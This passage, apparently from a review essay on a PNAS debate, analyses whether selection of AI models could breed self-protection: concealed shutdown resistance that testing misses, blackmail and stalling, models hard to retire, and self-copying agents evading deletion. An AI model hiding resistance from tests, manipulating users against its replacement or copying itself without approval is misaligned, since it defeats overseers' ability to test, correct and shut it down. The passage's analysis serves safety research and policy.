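A calculation supports Müller and colleagues' point about rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those tests help only if they resemble the situations that cause the failure.

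Concealed resistance is harder to deal with than rare resistance, because more of the same tests won't expose it. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 never resist shutdown, 30 resist openly, and 10 resist only when they don't think anyone is testing them. A developer who discards the 30 reduces the share of resisters from 40% to 14% (10 of the remaining 70), but repeating the test won't reduce it further.

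After that, the result depends on the hidden resisters' other traits. Suppose they work slightly more persistently, so developers base 10% more successors on each of them than on each of the other models. If successors resemble their predecessors, the hidden resisters' share rises from 14% to 30% in ten generations. If instead accidents in real use lead developers to drop a tenth of the hidden resisters in each generation, their share falls to about 5%.

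Boudry and Friederich anticipate the objection that a model could fake docility to protect itself. They argue that such a model must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness. But models can learn self-protection from human text before developers select among them, and it will then persist if selection fails to remove it.

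Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. If they do, escaping notice keeps whatever disposition produced the deception from being trained away, even if the model wants nothing. But concealment gives the model no advantage over an honest one unless it brings some other benefit.

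The foxes are a more hopeful precedent, since selection on behavior also lowered their stress hormones. But unlike a fox, a model may know what its developers are looking for, because it may have read about tests of this kind. So far, models don't seem to hide self-protection well. Some models that Zhang and colleagues studied showed it even when they recognized a probable test, so developers who looked for it could have found it. Developers would also have to look for milder forms, because selecting only against blackmail may leave models that argue and stall, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

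### Models that are hard to retire

Hendrycks describes two hypothetical AI systems, one that is easy to deactivate and another that an organization has built into its daily operations. The organization is more likely to deactivate the first. If the first has a 50% chance of surviving each annual review and the second has an 80% chance, then after five reviews the first has a 3% chance of still being in use and the second has a 33% chance.

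Users might resist retiring a model because the model is useful, because switching would be expensive, or because they are attached to it. Their resistance is not self-protection by the model, since the model does nothing to prevent its removal. The model would be protecting itself if it discouraged people from switching, for example by exaggerating the risks of a replacement. In neither case does the model need to have encountered a threat in training.

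An old model can also stay in service, perhaps because a hospital depends on it, without influencing later models, just as an animal can live long without having young. Its traits spread only if developers build on it, train new models on its answers, or copy the qualities that made users loyal. Companies have a commercial reason to copy those qualities, so they could end up selecting for models that people find hard to give up, even though nobody set out to make models protect themselves.

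A developer could reduce this pressure by deciding in advance when to retire each model and by not treating users' objections to retirement as evidence of quality. Researchers could test whether models that users strongly objected to losing show more self-protection than models whose retirement drew little objection. The two groups would have to be similarly useful, since users also object to losing models that work well.

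### Copying without human approval

The domestication argument depends on people controlling which systems get copied. If AI systems copied themselves without approval, any inherited trait that helped them avoid deletion would tend to spread. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous.

The number of unapproved copies changes from week to week as follows:

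copies next week = copies now × (1 + new copies made by each) × (1 − share deleted)

Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.2 new copies a week and defenders delete 25% of all copies each week. The population shrinks to 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 times its size each week, while a variant that evades half the deletions grows to 1.2 × 0.875 = 1.05 times its size. If there were 1,000 ordinary copies and one copy of the variant at the start, after a year there would be on average about four ordinary copies and 13 of the variant. Deletion selects for copies that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

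Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over reproduction has to be absolute, but under the equation, slightly weaker control may be enough. If defenders deleted 40% of ordinary copies each week, the same variant would lose 20% of its copies to deletion and shrink by 4% a week after counting new copies. Imperfect control can succeed if it eliminates every variant before a better evader appears.

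Copying alone doesn't produce this kind of evolution, because exact copies all evade deletion equally well. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses have no source of mutations. AI agents could create variation by editing their own instructions or retraining their copies. These changes could be deliberate, so agents might adapt much faster than bacteria do. Boudry and Friederich argue that such planned change would no longer be blind selection. But it would still produce self-protection if the agents planned it to avoid deletion.

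Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that differing copies have competed over many generations.

Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, by accident or through malice, but he compares it to computer viruses, which defenders have kept in check for decades. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, so AI systems that escaped human control might stay docile for a while. The fox experiment, which also bred an aggressive line, gives some idea of how long that might last. *Fear and Foxes* points out that if the founders were already partly tame, the aggressive line may show how quickly selection can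 undo tameness.

Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to keep self-copying agents from spreading, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve, and should assess both the model and the whole system around it. One possible measure is the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone deletes it. If that number is above one, the population can be expected to grow.
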